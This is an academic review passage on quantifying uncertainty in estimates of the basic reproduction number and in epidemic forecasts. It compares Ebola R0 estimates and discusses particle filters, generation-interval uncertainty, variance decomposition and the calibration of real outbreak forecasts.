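Taylor and colleagues applied their method to the West African epidemic, using WHO's cumulative counts from the date each country passed 50 cases until 7 September 2014. Nobody knew what share of transmission occurred after death, so they drew it at random between 10% and 40% for each simulation. Their intervals therefore include some uncertainty about the generation interval as well as process noise.

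Two groups had published estimates during the epidemic. Althaus (2014), in *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak*, fitted a deterministic SEIR model with Poisson errors to cumulative cases and deaths. Aylward, Barboza and colleagues (2014), who wrote *Ebola virus disease in West Africa* as the WHO Ebola Response Team, had access to detailed records of about 4,000 patients.

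| Estimate of R0 (95% interval) | Guinea | Liberia | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althaus | 1.51 (1.50–1.52) | 1.59 (1.57–1.60) | 2.53 (2.41–2.67) |
| Aylward and colleagues (WHO team) | 1.71 (1.44–2.01) | 1.83 (1.72–1.94) | 2.02 (1.79–2.26) |
| Taylor and colleagues | 1.24 (1.04–1.42) | 2.06 (1.93–2.27) | 1.71 (1.40–1.82) |

Althaus's interval for Guinea is far narrower than the floor. Guinea had reported 607 cases by 20 August, when the data end. An outbreak of 607 infections, all fully observed, would give an interval of about 1.39 to 1.64, and even 10,000 such infections would give about 1.48 to 1.54.

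Even with wider intervals, the estimates disagree. For Liberia and Sierra Leone, Taylor and colleagues' interval barely overlaps the WHO team's, and Althaus's overlaps neither. For Guinea, Taylor and colleagues' interval lies entirely below the other two. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, because all three groups studied the same epidemic, and if it grew unusually fast by chance, that would have affected all three estimates.

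The analyses by Althaus and by Taylor and colleagues imply roughly the same growth rate for Ebola in Liberia, and most of the gap between their R0 estimates comes from the generation interval. Althaus fixed the incubation period at 5.3 days and the infectious period at 5.61 days, based on a 1995 outbreak in Congo, which gives a mean generation interval of about 11 days. Taylor and colleagues' assumptions imply about 18 days. Althaus's R0 of 1.59 corresponds to a growth rate of 0.048 per day. Putting that growth rate into Taylor and colleagues' formula, with a quarter of transmission occurring after death, gives an R0 of 2.14, well within their interval.

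In Sierra Leone, the choice of dates matters more. *Transmission dynamics and control of Ebola virus disease (EVD)* splits the country's data into an early phase with a growth rate of 0.085 per day and a later one with 0.021, and suggests that clusters in hospitals may have caused the fast start. If generation intervals follow a gamma distribution with the review's mean of 12 days and standard deviation of 5.2 days, these rates imply R0 values of 2.5 and 1.3. Althaus's estimate of 2.53 describes the very beginning of the outbreak, because the model lets transmission decline from then on. Taylor and colleagues fitted one constant rate to the whole period and got 1.71.

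The WHO team's figures describe yet another period. According to the methods section of *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa* (2014), the team tracked the reproduction number over time, using the dates when patients' symptoms began, and took R0 from the early stages, when transmission was highest. This probably helps to explain the gap in Guinea, where the cumulative count rose only from 398 to 410 between mid-June and mid-July. A single exponential curve averages over that lull, while an estimate from the early growth phase excludes it.

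Assuming a constant R0 also caused problems later in the epidemic. Taylor and colleagues projected case numbers eight weeks ahead from their intervals, and Liberia's reported cases were far below the projected range. They think transmission had probably already fallen because of changes in behaviour or control measures. An interval for a constant R0 cannot allow for such a fall, even if the analyst includes demographic stochasticity.

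All three analyses treat each country as one well-mixed population. Wang and Valdano (2026), in *Redefining and estimating the early-phase reproduction ratio for epidemic outbreaks*, show that it is not obvious which number R0 should be when a population is made up of connected communities. In one of their examples, each case in a community infects 0.1 others there, but can also infect people in a second community where each case infects 2. Suppose the first community is a village, the second is a city, and each infected villager infects 0.5 people in the city on average. An infected villager then infects 0.6 people in total, but with Poisson offspring still starts a large epidemic 35% of the time, as often as a case in an isolated community with an R0 of 1.23. Taking 0.6 as R0 would wrongly suggest that the disease will die out. Once the epidemic is established in the city, it grows with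 a reproduction number of 2. These three numbers measure different things, so a narrow interval around one of them may be no use to someone who needs another.

### Fitting the hidden epidemic directly

Taylor and colleagues' method reduces each outbreak to its growth rate. A partially observed stochastic model, like the one King and colleagues fitted to Ebola data, uses every count. The analyst looks for values of R0 that make the whole series reasonably probable.

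To average over the many hidden epidemics that could have produced the counts, analysts often use a particle filter, a form of sequential Monte Carlo. Lewis, Parrella and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian approximations for fast Bayesian inference of partially observed branching processes*, describe the standard version. For a given R0, the analyst starts with a few hundred or a few thousand simulated epidemics, called particles, and repeats three steps for each new count:

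- Simulate: run every particle forward to the next count, with chance in transmission.
- Weight: calculate how probable the actual count would be if that particle were the real epidemic.
- Resample: draw a new set of particles from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights, so that good matches multiply and poor ones disappear.

Suppose there are three particles, with 20, 40 and 80 infections this week. Half of infections are reported, and the reported count is 22. The table compares the particles' weights under Poisson reporting and under overdispersed reporting (negative binomial with κ = 0.2).

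| Infections in the particle | Expected count | Share of weight, Poisson | Share of weight, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.5% | 13% |
| 40 | 20 | 98.6% | 56% |
| 80 | 40 | 0.9% | 30% |

With Poisson reporting, the filter practically discards the first and third particles, because reporting errors could hardly explain counts so far from the expected ones. With κ = 0.2, all three remain plausible. The method allows for both kinds of noise by attributing an unexpected count to transmission or to reporting according to how variable each one is in the model, and later counts can change that attribution.

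The average probability across particles estimates how likely this week's count was, given R0 and the earlier counts. In the Poisson case above, it is 0.026. The product of these averages over all weeks estimates the likelihood for that value of R0. To get an interval, an analyst can repeat the calculation for many values of R0 and keep those whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

A Bayesian analyst can instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores the possible values of R0 in a random walk. Suppose the walk is at R0 = 2 and the next proposal is 2.1. If the prior probability times the likelihood is higher at 2.1, the walk moves there. If it is 40% as high, the walk moves with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays at 2. After many thousands of steps, the share of time spent in any range approximates the posterior probability of that range, and the central 95% of the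 values visited form a credible interval. Lewis and colleagues note that although the particle filter only estimates the likelihood, the walk still settles on the correct posterior distribution because the estimates are right on average.

The analyst can also skip the particle filter and let MCMC sample the unknown numbers of infections along with R0. Li and colleagues did this in their comparison of models with and without overdispersion. They used three widely available programs, JAGS, NIMBLE and Stan, and found no clear difference in the quality of the results. The programs generally ran faster when the number of infections could take any positive value instead of only whole numbers, and the estimates were about as good.

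Li and colleagues also show that an analyst can estimate R0 well without estimating every other parameter well. An epidemic may look small because officials are missing many cases or because only part of the population is susceptible. The researchers could not easily distinguish these explanations with their models, and their estimates of the proportion of cases reported and the proportion of people susceptible had large errors. They still estimated R0 well when the model included enough variability, even though they also had to estimate the generation interval.

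These results come from a favourable test, because Li and colleagues drew the true parameters of each simulated epidemic from the same prior distribution that they used in the fit. They had good reason to do so, since placing the truth at the centre of the prior every time would have made the intervals look better than they were. But it means that the prior was always right on average, which may not be the case during a real outbreak of a new disease.

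Computing time is the main practical obstacle. An epidemic takes longer to simulate as the number of infections grows, so a particle filter slows down just as an outbreak becomes urgent. Lewis and colleagues avoid most of the simulation by assuming that, given today's state, the state at the next count follows a normal distribution. They then need only its mean and variance, which they can calculate exactly, much as one can calculate m(t) and V(t) for a birth–death process. A Kalman filter combines these with the new count in a single step.

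On 25 days of simulated SEIR data with an R0 of 2.8, the particle filter took 570 seconds and the normal approximation took 1.9 seconds. With an R0 of 4.67, the particle filter took almost 50 minutes and the approximation took 1.7 seconds. The approximation also took about a minute and a half to fit a model with a reproduction number that changed every week to 98 days of COVID-19 data from Victoria, Australia. Lewis and colleagues considered the particle filter impractical for that data.

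The approximation is least accurate when there are few infections, which is when early forecasts are made. A normal distribution has no cut-off at zero, so it allows negative numbers of infectious people. As a result, the method tends to overestimate how many people are infected, and less growth is then enough to explain the counts. Its estimates of R0 were too low, most clearly for an outbreak with a true R0 of 1.12. Lewis and colleagues suggest using the particle filter while numbers are small and switching to the approximation later. In their tests this hybrid was closer to the exact answer than the approximation alone, but with an R0 of 2.8 it still took 226 seconds. They also fixed everything except R0 at its true value, so their comparison measures the error from the approximation and not the full uncertainty of a real analysis.

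*Likelihood Approach for Calibration of Stochastic Epidemic Models* (Zimmer, Yaesoubi and Cohen, 2017) tests a related approximation in a broader comparison, using simulated outbreaks of a new virus with imperfect weekly counts. The method approximates the size of random fluctuations around the expected epidemic and updates the estimated state with each count. In most scenarios it clearly outperformed a particle filter, another type of Kalman filter, and a likelihood that treats the counts as independent Poisson numbers. An approximation can beat a particle filter because a particle filter is exact only with an unlimited number of particles, and a limited number may include few epidemics that resemble the real one.

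### More data can lower coverage

Many analysts use ready-made estimators of R0 that need only a series of counts and a generation interval. O'Driscoll, Harry and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Analysis of Statistical Methods to Estimate the Reproduction Number*, tested seven of them on simulated epidemics. They fitted each method to the first 6 weeks of data, then to the first 9, 12 and 15, as an analyst would during a real outbreak. With a mean generation time of 20 days, these periods covered about two to five generations. They gave every method the correct distribution of generation times.

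The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true R0, from the worst method to the best.

| Noise added to the counts | Coverage at 6 weeks | Coverage at 15 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46–96% | 25–75% |
| Poisson | 54–92% | 50–74% |
| Negative binomial | 51–98% | 45–90% |

Coverage fell for every method at every level of noise as the series got longer, even though the estimates improved. Without added noise, the average error in R0 at 6 weeks ranged from 0.68 to 1.29 across methods, mostly because the estimates were too high. At 15 weeks it ranged from 0.32 to 0.48. But the intervals shrank faster than the errors. For example, if an estimate is 0.3 too high on average and its interval is plus or minus 1, the interval contains the true value about 91% of the time. If more data narrow the interval to plus or minus 0.3 and the bias stays the same, coverage drops to 50%.

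Good coverage did not always mean that a method was good, either. The Wallinga and Teunis method, which estimates who probably infected whom from the dates of cases, had the best coverage without noise. But its intervals were very wide, about 3.7 on average, and hardly changed when O'Driscoll and colleagues added noise. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the counts gave intervals that responded strongly to noise, with their average width rising from 0.87 without noise to 4.13 with negative binomial noise. Without noise, this method had the lowest coverage of all at 15 weeks, because a nearly perfect line gave it a very narrow interval around a biased estimate.

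O'Driscoll and colleagues created their simulations by adding randomness to a deterministic SEIR model, so the simulations are probably a mild test of process noise. The noise-free results still show that the methods can fail even without randomness.

Early overestimates can also mislead officials about the effect of control measures. If estimates of R0 start too high and fall as data accumulate, transmission appears to be slowing. O'Driscoll and colleagues point to an early analysis of COVID-19 in China, whose estimate of the reproduction number fell from 7.93 on 29 December 2019 to 2.60 on 18 January 2020. The analysis attributed the fall to control measures, but most of it came before 2 January, and no major measures had begun by then.

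### Uncertainty in the generation interval

O'Driscoll and colleagues' methods had the advantage of a known generation interval. *Epidemic modelling* (2008) points out that without prior knowledge of generation times, an analyst can get only crude estimates of R0.

An interval for R0 should therefore include uncertainty about both the growth rate and the generation interval. In the SIR model, R0 = 1 + rT, and if the errors in r and T are small and independent, the squared standard error of R0 is approximately

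T² × (squared error of r) + r² × (squared error of T).

Suppose that in the running example r is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.01, and T is 5 days with a standard error of half a day. The interval for R0 is then 2 plus or minus 0.22, or plus or minus 0.10 if the analyst ignores the uncertainty in T. If more case counts reduce the error in r to a quarter of its size, the full interval barely changes, to plus or minus 0.20, but the interval without the uncertainty in T shrinks to plus or minus 0.02. Collecting more case counts therefore makes the second interval understate the uncertainty in R0 by more.

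Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, found this problem in the first estimates for SARS-CoV-2. They compared seven analyses of the outbreak in Wuhan that appeared online between 23 and 26 January 2020. These relied on similar data, yet their estimates ranged from about 2 to 5.5. To compare them, Park and colleagues expressed each in terms of three quantities: the growth rate r, the mean generation interval G, and the relative spread of generation intervals. The last of these, v, is the variance divided by the square of the mean. If generation intervals follow a gamma distribution,

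R0 = (1 + vrG)^(1/v).

This is the earlier gamma formula with a shape of 1/v, so more varied intervals imply a lower R0. (Park and colleagues write κ for v, which has nothing to do with κ for reporting.)

Every study that reported v fixed it at a single value, which ranged from 0 to 1 across studies. Park and colleagues pooled all seven studies with a Bayesian model and got a growth rate of 0.17 per day, a mean generation interval of 8.5 days and a v of 0.5. The table shows the formula's results at their 95% limits for each quantity, with the other two held at their central values.

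| Quantity varied | 95% interval | Resulting R0 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate r, per day | 0.12–0.25 | 2.3–4.3 |
| Mean generation interval G, days | 7.6–9.6 | 2.7–3.3 |
| Relative spread v | 0.26–1.10 | 3.4–2.4 |
| Growth rate r, if four times more certain | 0.16–0.19 | 2.8–3.3 |

In late January 2020, the growth rate was the largest source of uncertainty in R0. If the uncertainty in the growth rate had been a quarter as large, the spread of generation intervals, which most analysts treat as a technical detail, would have mattered more.

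With all three sources included, Park and colleagues' pooled R0 was 3.0, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.6, which was wider than the intervals from all but one of the studies. One group had originally reported 3.8, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.0. On 28 January, it revised this to 3.11, with an interval of 2.39 to 4.13, more than four times as wide. Park and colleagues think that even their pooled interval is more likely to be too narrow than too wide, because they pooled the seven studies as if they were independent, although the studies used overlapping data.

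To include this uncertainty, an analyst can draw a value of r from its estimated distribution, draw G and v from theirs, and calculate R0. After several thousand repetitions, the central 95% of the results form the interval. If the method simulates epidemics, the analyst should draw the latent and infectious periods before each simulation, because they affect both the amount of process noise and the conversion to R0. Taylor and colleagues did something similar with the share of transmission after death.

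Genetic analyses of the virus show the same effect. *Insights into the Early Epidemic Spread of Ebola in Sierra Leone* estimates R0 from differences between viral genetic sequences, which reveal how quickly chains of infection branched. With the incubation period fixed at 5.6 days, R0 was 2.18 (interval 1.46 to 3.22). When the model estimated the incubation period too, R0 was still 2.18 but the interval widened to 1.24 to 3.55. Both intervals are much wider than those estimated from case counts in Sierra Leone.

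An interval that includes all of this can still be wrong if the reporting rate changes. One of the seven SARS-CoV-2 studies estimated an R0 of 5.47 (interval 4.16 to 7.10), assuming a constant reporting rate. Chinese authorities released official diagnostic guidelines on 17 January, in the middle of the study period. When the researchers assumed that reporting had doubled between 17 and 20 January, R0 fell to 3.30 (interval 2.73 to 3.96). The two intervals do not overlap, so an analyst who suspects such a change should either model it or publish both results.

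## How uncertainty grows in forecasts of case numbers

An interval for R0 describes how a disease has spread so far. A forecast of next month's cases projects that spread forward from the number of people infectious today. Errors in the forecast can come from four sources: the parameter estimates, the estimate of how many people are infectious today, chance in who infects whom from now on, and reporting errors in future counts.

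### Four parts of the variance

The law of total variance shows how much each source contributes. Let Y be the quantity to forecast, and let X be something the forecaster doesn't know. Then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The first term on the right is how much the average forecast would vary with X. The second is the average variance that would remain if the forecaster knew X.

Suppose the forecaster could learn the missing facts one at a time: the parameters θ, then the number of people infectious today, I0, and then the number of future infections, H. Applying the law at each step gives

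The variance of a forecast case count Y is the sum of four terms, Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | θ]) + E[Var(E[Y | θ, I0] | θ)] + E[Var(E[Y | θ, I0, H] | θ, I0)] + E[Var(Y | θ, I0, H)], where θ is the model's parameters, I0 is the number of people infected when the forecast starts, and H is the course of infections after that. In order, the terms are the variance from uncertainty about the parameters, uncertainty about the initial number of infections, process noise, and observation noise.

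The four terms come, in order, from uncertainty about the parameters, uncertainty about the current number of infections, future process noise and future observation noise. Taking Y as the logarithm of the case count is useful because errors that multiply as the count grows add on a log scale. A small variance in Y is roughly the squared relative error in the count.

With complete records of B infections, the standard error of the transmission rate is β/√B. In the running example, if investigators have fully observed 400 infections, this is 0.4/20 = 0.02 per day. If they also know the recovery rate, the growth rate r has the same standard error. Over 28 days, an error of 0.02 per day adds up to 0.56 on the log scale. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, to 1.1, so the error in r alone can multiply or divide the forecast by e^1.1, or about 3. If 100 people are infectious today, the central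 forecast is 27,000 and the interval runs from 9,000 to 81,000.

Future process noise is much smaller. For 100 infectious people, the birth–death formula gives a relative error of 17% after 28 days, which multiplies or divides the forecast by about 1.4. Even this overstates the effect of chance, because about 200 of the 400 people would normally still be infectious, which would reduce the relative error to 12%.

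The next table adds the other two parts. It assumes that the number infectious today is uncertain by 15%, because the latest reports are incomplete, and that future weekly counts have a reporting probability of 0.5 and an overdispersion κ of 0.05. The entries are approximate variances on the log scale, with each source's share of the total in brackets.

| Source of variance | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
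|---|---|---|---|
| Error in r | 0.020 (17%) | 0.078 (44%) | 0.314 (75%) |
| Current infections | 0.023 (19%) | 0.023 (12%) | 0.023 (5%) |
| Future process noise | 0.023 (19%) | 0.028 (16%) | 0.030 (7%) |
| Future observation noise | 0.053 (45%) | 0.051 (28%) | 0.050 (12%) |
| 95% interval: multiply or divide by | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

On a log scale, only the forecast error due to uncertainty in the growth rate r keeps growing, and its variance rises with the square of the forecast horizon. An error in the estimate of today's infections stays the same size relative to the forecast, because growth multiplies the whole forecast equally. The error from demographic stochasticity soon levels off, and relative reporting errors are about as large next month as next week.

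The table assumes a constant transmission rate. If the logarithm of the rate follows a random walk with σ = 0.02 per day, the variance from future process noise is higher by 0.007 after one week, 0.06 after two and 0.47 after four. After about 19 days, this drift contributes more variance than the error in r. At four weeks, the interval then runs from the forecast divided by 6.3 to the forecast multiplied by 6.3, compared with a factor of 3.5 when the rate is constant.

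*Simulation of the COVID-19 epidemic on the social network of Slovenia* separated the sources of forecast uncertainty by holding one fixed at a time and measuring how much the variation between simulations fell. In an uncontrolled epidemic, fixing the transmission parameters reduced the variation most. Fixing the initial infections and the social network reduced it only until about day 10. The simulations were far more detailed than the running example, but the order of importance is similar.

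One way to separate the effects of uncertain parameters from those of chance is to draw several sets of parameters and simulate many outbreaks with each. Differences between the sets' averages come from the parameters, and differences within a set come from chance. *Predictability of infectious disease outbreak severity* used a larger version of this design for chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, with ten parameter samples for each of 7,396 combinations of local parameters and contact networks. It also estimated how much variance came from interactions between parameters and networks.

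The order in which the forecaster learns the facts can change the shares in the four-part formula, but not the total variance. If ρ is uncertain, so is the number of people infectious today. Learning ρ first assigns that shared uncertainty to the parameters, whereas learning the number of infections first would assign it to current infections.

A forecaster who only needs the total uncertainty can simulate all four sources together. For each simulation, they draw the parameters and current infections jointly from the fitted model, run the epidemic forward with random variation in transmission, and apply the reporting process. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* describes forecasts of this kind. Its forecasts hold susceptibility to infection at the latest estimated level, so they leave out uncertainty about future changes in transmission.

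### Why process noise counts twice

In the running example, investigators recorded every infection, so the standard error of 0.02 in r comes entirely from chance in past transmission, not from reporting errors. Process noise therefore affects the forecast in two ways. It makes the estimate of r uncertain, and it makes future infections vary even if r is exactly right. After 28 days, the uncertainty in r contributes about ten times as much variance as future demographic stochasticity.

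In longer forecasts, the error in r contributes more variance than future demographic stochasticity at any outbreak size. About half of everyone infected so far is still infectious in the running example, so total infections and current infections grow together, and both variances shrink by the same factor as they do. With complete records, the error in r becomes the larger source after about five days, whether the outbreak has infected 400 people or 40,000.

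A deterministic fit to past data can understate the uncertainty in the growth rate r, and simulating chance in future transmission does not correct this. Suppose an analyst fits an exponential curve to 400 fully reported cases, assuming Poisson errors. The fit gives r a standard error of about 0.01, but the estimate actually varies by about 0.03 between epidemics. To get a 95% interval at 28 days, the analyst would divide and multiply the forecast by 1.7. Simulating future transmission from 100 infectious people raises this factor to 1.9. The correct factor, which also accounts for the full variation in the estimate of r, is about 5.4.

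King and colleagues' deterministic forecast band for Sierra Leone understated the uncertainty in the parameters and left out future process noise. Future process noise can still matter in short forecasts. *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty* (2026) notes that deterministic models can easily include parameter uncertainty but may be less suitable for small populations and short periods.

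### How variance passes between generations

Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty* that forecasters badly underestimate risk when they consider only uncertainty about parameters (epistemic uncertainty) and ignore the randomness of the epidemic itself (aleatoric uncertainty).

Their model starts with one infected person, who infects others at random. Each of those people starts a smaller outbreak that develops independently. Let V(t, l) be the variance, at time t, of the number infected in an outbreak that starts with one infection at time l. Then

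V(t, l) = A(t, l) + C(t, l) + ∫₀^(t − l) V(t, l + u) λ(l, u) du.

Here A is the variance from how long the first person stays infectious, and C is the variance from how many people they infect and when. λ(l, u) is the average rate at which the first person infects others u days after catching the disease. The integral adds up the variances of the outbreaks started by the people they infect. This is a renewal equation, like the one that links R0 to the generation interval, but for variance instead of new infections.

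Because variance passes down the chain of infection, one wave of an epidemic can make the next less predictable. Penn and colleagues show this in a simulated epidemic in which transmission rises and falls. The second wave is smaller than the first on average, but its variance is larger. Most of the variance comes from individual infections early on, but later most of it has built up from earlier generations.

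Penn and colleagues also prove that the number of infections is overdispersed, meaning that its variance exceeds its mean, as soon as the people infected by the first case could have infected others. This happens even without superspreading, when the number of people each person infects follows a Poisson distribution. For example, with R0 = 2 and Poisson offspring, an outbreak that starts with one case has an average of 256 cases in its eighth generation. The variance is 255 times the mean, so the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean. Superspreading adds more variance, as Penn and colleagues acknowledge, but forecasters need to account for process noise even without it.

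Penn and colleagues split the variance of a forecast that starts midway through an epidemic into chance in later cases and uncertainty about when the existing cases were infected. Infection times matter because someone infected yesterday will probably infect more people from now on than someone infected two weeks ago. Two outbreaks with 400 infections so far can therefore have different expected numbers of future cases, even if R0 is the same in both.

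### Chance in the SARS and COVID-19 forecasts

Penn and colleagues applied their method to daily SARS cases in Hong Kong in 2003. They first estimated how transmission changed over the whole epidemic, then calculated what else could have happened. At the upper end of the estimated transmission rates, the outbreak might have died out or grown to more than six times its actual size.

They then forecast from day 60, using only earlier data. They held the transmission measure, which is close to the reproduction number, at either 0.38 or 0.83, the ends of its 95% interval. The forecast with only parameter uncertainty contained the actual outcome, but the full uncertainty was 1.3 times larger. If this means an interval 1.3 times as wide, and errors are roughly normal, leaving out chance would reduce coverage from 95% to about 87%.

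The effect was larger in their COVID-19 analysis. They simulated the British epidemic from 31 January 2020, using estimates available by 16 March, including an R0 between 2 and 4, and assumed that the number of deaths was unknown. When they included only parameter uncertainty, the range contained the actual number of deaths by 16 March. When they added chance in transmission, the epidemic could have caused more than four times as many deaths. Even if transmission had stopped on 17 March, the upper end of the range for later deaths was 2.5 times the number that actually occurred.

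That simulation starts near the beginning of the epidemic and uses no later data, so it suits a country with almost no surveillance. An estimate of the number of people infected by mid-March would have removed much of the uncertainty caused by chance events early in the epidemic.

Penn and colleagues call parameter uncertainty alone "a vast underestimate" of the overall uncertainty, but they say chance would matter less if their transmission measure stayed above 1 for a sustained period. They consider this rare, because immunity, behaviour and control measures tend to bring the measure back to around 1. However, it is often well above 1 early in an outbreak, when a health ministry most needs a first forecast.

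The next table uses the running example to compare a transmission rate of 0.4 per day with one of 0.2, at which the reproduction number is exactly 1. In both cases, 100 people are infectious, and the analyst has complete records of 400 infections at the current transmission rate and forecasts the number infectious 28 days ahead. When the reproduction number is 1, the squared relative error from demographic stochasticity is 2βt/I0, so it keeps rising instead of levelling off.

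| | Reproduction number 2 | Reproduction number 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation from error in r (log scale) | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation from future process noise | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Coverage of a 95% interval without future process noise | 94% | 79% |
| Coverage of a 95% interval without parameter uncertainty | 44% | 87% |

Leaving out future process noise barely reduces coverage when the reproduction number is 2 and the interval for r is correct, but it is a serious mistake when the reproduction number is 1. Penn and colleagues' strong conclusion therefore applies best to outbreaks that are small or barely growing. They also find that the variance of a forecast grows with the square of the mean. The range of possible case numbers therefore becomes much wider as the epidemic grows, but the relative error from chance need not increase.

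They also assume in their model that infected people behave independently and mix evenly. They point out that local contact networks could limit how much outbreaks vary, while shared changes in behaviour could add uncertainty that the model leaves out.

### Stochastic forecasts with exact parameters

Some forecasters make the opposite mistake of simulating chance in transmission carefully but using a single value for each parameter. In the running example with R0 = 2, this cuts the coverage of a four-week forecast to 44%. Running more simulations makes the forecast distribution smoother, but its range stays too narrow.

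Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks*, examine this problem for forecasts of whether an outbreak will take off. Such forecasts often use a probability generating function, which stores the offspring distribution in one formula:

G(x) = p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² + …

Here p₀ is the probability that a case infects nobody, p₁ the probability that it infects one person, and so on. The extinction probability u is the smallest solution of u = G(u) between 0 and 1. The calculation treats every p as exact, so u does not include uncertainty about their values.

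Boudreau and colleagues changed the probabilities slightly at random, rescaled them to add up to 1, and solved for u again. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of R0 and k, and used the proportional changes in u to calculate a sensitivity score. When k was above about 0.3, the forecast was most sensitive near R0 = 1, the threshold for a large epidemic. When transmission was more uneven, with k at or below 0.3, sensitivity peaked at higher values of R0, so a forecaster cannot assume the result is reliable just because R0 is clearly above 1.

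The error in a forecast depends both on how sensitive the forecast is to its inputs and on how wrong those inputs are. The table covers three of the diseases that Boudreau and colleagues examined.

| Outbreak | R0 (95% interval) | k (95% interval) | Sensitivity score | Probability of a large epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, Italy, 2009 | 1.32 (1.30–1.34) | 8.09 (5.17–11.79) | 0.52–0.54 | 37–42% |
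| Mpox, UK, 2022–2023 | 1.82 (1.52–2.18) | 0.30 (0.18–0.54) | 0.25–0.39 | 13–35% |
| SARS-CoV-2, China, 2020 | 2.50 (1.4–3.9) | 0.10 (0.04–0.2) | 0.08–0.28 | 6–21% |

The influenza forecast is the most sensitive but has the narrowest range, because researchers had estimated R0 precisely. The SARS-CoV-2 forecast is less sensitive, but its inputs are so uncertain that the probability of a large epidemic varies more than threefold. Boudreau and colleagues recommend preparing for the worst case when sensitivity is high. The table suggests that officials should also look at the uncertainty in R0 and k.

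The method assumes an unlimited population and a fixed offspring distribution, and it doesn't forecast cases by date. An error in the growth rate r distorts forecasts of case numbers more the further ahead they go, because its effect compounds each day.

### Ebola forecasts with a drifting transmission rate

A forecasting method is well calibrated if its 50% intervals contain the outcome 50% of the time, its 95% intervals contain it 95% of the time, and so on for every other level. Researchers can check this over many forecasts of one epidemic.

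*Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model* tested an Ebola model on simulated epidemics resembling the one in Liberia. The model combines a standard SEIR structure with a transmission rate that drifts at random. It is called semi-mechanistic because it does not include a cause for the drift. The modellers made forecasts by holding the rate at its latest value. In the scenario they examined most closely, the coverage of the 95% intervals was consistent with 95% up to ten weeks ahead. The 50% intervals became too wide, containing 50–60% of the counts at short horizons but over 70% at ten weeks.

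By ten weeks, fewer than 40% of the counts were above the median forecast, a sign that the model predicted too many cases. One reason may be that the simulated epidemics slowed down while the model assumed no change. The latest transmission rate was also hard to estimate. With an incubation period of six days and a week's delay in reporting, today's count reflects infections from about 13 days ago. The model relies on the random walk to estimate the transmission rate since then.

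The modellers had used a similar method during the real epidemic. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* checked their weekly forecasts for the Western Area of Sierra Leone, with 21 to 24 forecasts at each horizon up to four weeks. For each forecast, the researchers calculated the predicted probability of a count below the actual one. If a model is well calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives p-values from a test for an even spread. The researchers treated p-values of 0.1 or more as no evidence of poor calibration, and p-values of 0.01 or less as good evidence of it.

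| Forecast method | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new noise, fixed transmission rate | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 | <0.01 |
| No new noise, drifting transmission rate | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 | <0.01 |
| New noise, fixed transmission rate | 0.02 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| New noise, drifting transmission rate | 0.02 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

Every version that included new noise (demographic stochasticity and reporting errors during the forecast period) was poorly calibrated at every horizon. This includes the version the team published during the epidemic, which used new noise with a fixed rate. These results seem to contradict the argument for including all four parts of the variance.

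The forecasts without new noise were still very uncertain because each simulated path started from a different plausible transmission rate and number of infections, both estimated with a stochastic model. In the final fit, the 90% interval for the reproduction number in early November 2014 ran from 0.4 to 3.7. Adding noise on top of this wide range may have made the forecasts too spread out, although the test doesn't show whether they were too wide or too narrow.

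By comparison, a deterministic SEIR model with a constant transmission rate was poorly calibrated even one week ahead (p = 0.03) and missed the epidemic's downturn. The results suggest that allowing for past changes in transmission mattered more than adding new noise to the forecast.

The best-calibrated method gave wide forecasts that tended to be too high, and both problems worsened the further ahead it forecast. On a score that measures both accuracy and appropriate confidence, where lower is better, it scored 50 at two weeks ahead and 81 at three. A simple time-series model with no epidemiology scored 43 and 53. During the epidemic, the team had published forecasts only up to three weeks ahead because they considered longer ones inappropriate.

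Another set of West African Ebola forecasts had intervals that were too narrow. *Using digital surveillance tools for near real-time mapping* estimated the reproduction number from two weeks of data and projected cases over the next four weeks. The 95% intervals contained only 49% of weekly counts when the forecasts used data from ProMED, an online disease-reporting service, and 54% when they used WHO data. The researchers found no systematic bias in the ProMED forecasts, so a tendency to predict too many or too few cases does not explain the low coverage.

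### Diphtheria in Bangladesh

In late 2017, diphtheria spread through camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. Finger, Funk and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time analysis of the diphtheria outbreak in forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals*, describe the forecasts they made for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. They used a deterministic SEIR model with uncertain parameters and overdispersed reporting. The results below come from the final version of the model, which they reran on the data available at each date.

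| Forecast date | Quantity | Forecast (95% interval) | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | Cases in Balukhali camp on 19 December | 303 (122–599) | 54 |
| 20 December | Cases up to the end of the year | 912 (367–2,183) | 616 |
| 26 December | Cases up to the end of the year | 270 (124–583) | 252 |

The one-week forecast from 12 December missed the outcome, while the intervals of the two later forecasts, 11 and 5 days ahead, contained the outcomes. Three results are too few to estimate coverage at any horizon. However, the interval from 20 December covers almost a sixfold range, which shows that a deterministic model can produce wide intervals if its parameters and reporting are uncertain enough.

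The first forecast failed largely because of the data. Patients were coming to the clinic sooner after their symptoms began, but the correction for delays still relied on earlier patients, who had waited longer, so it added too many unreported cases to the most recent days. The epidemic had in fact peaked on 10 December.

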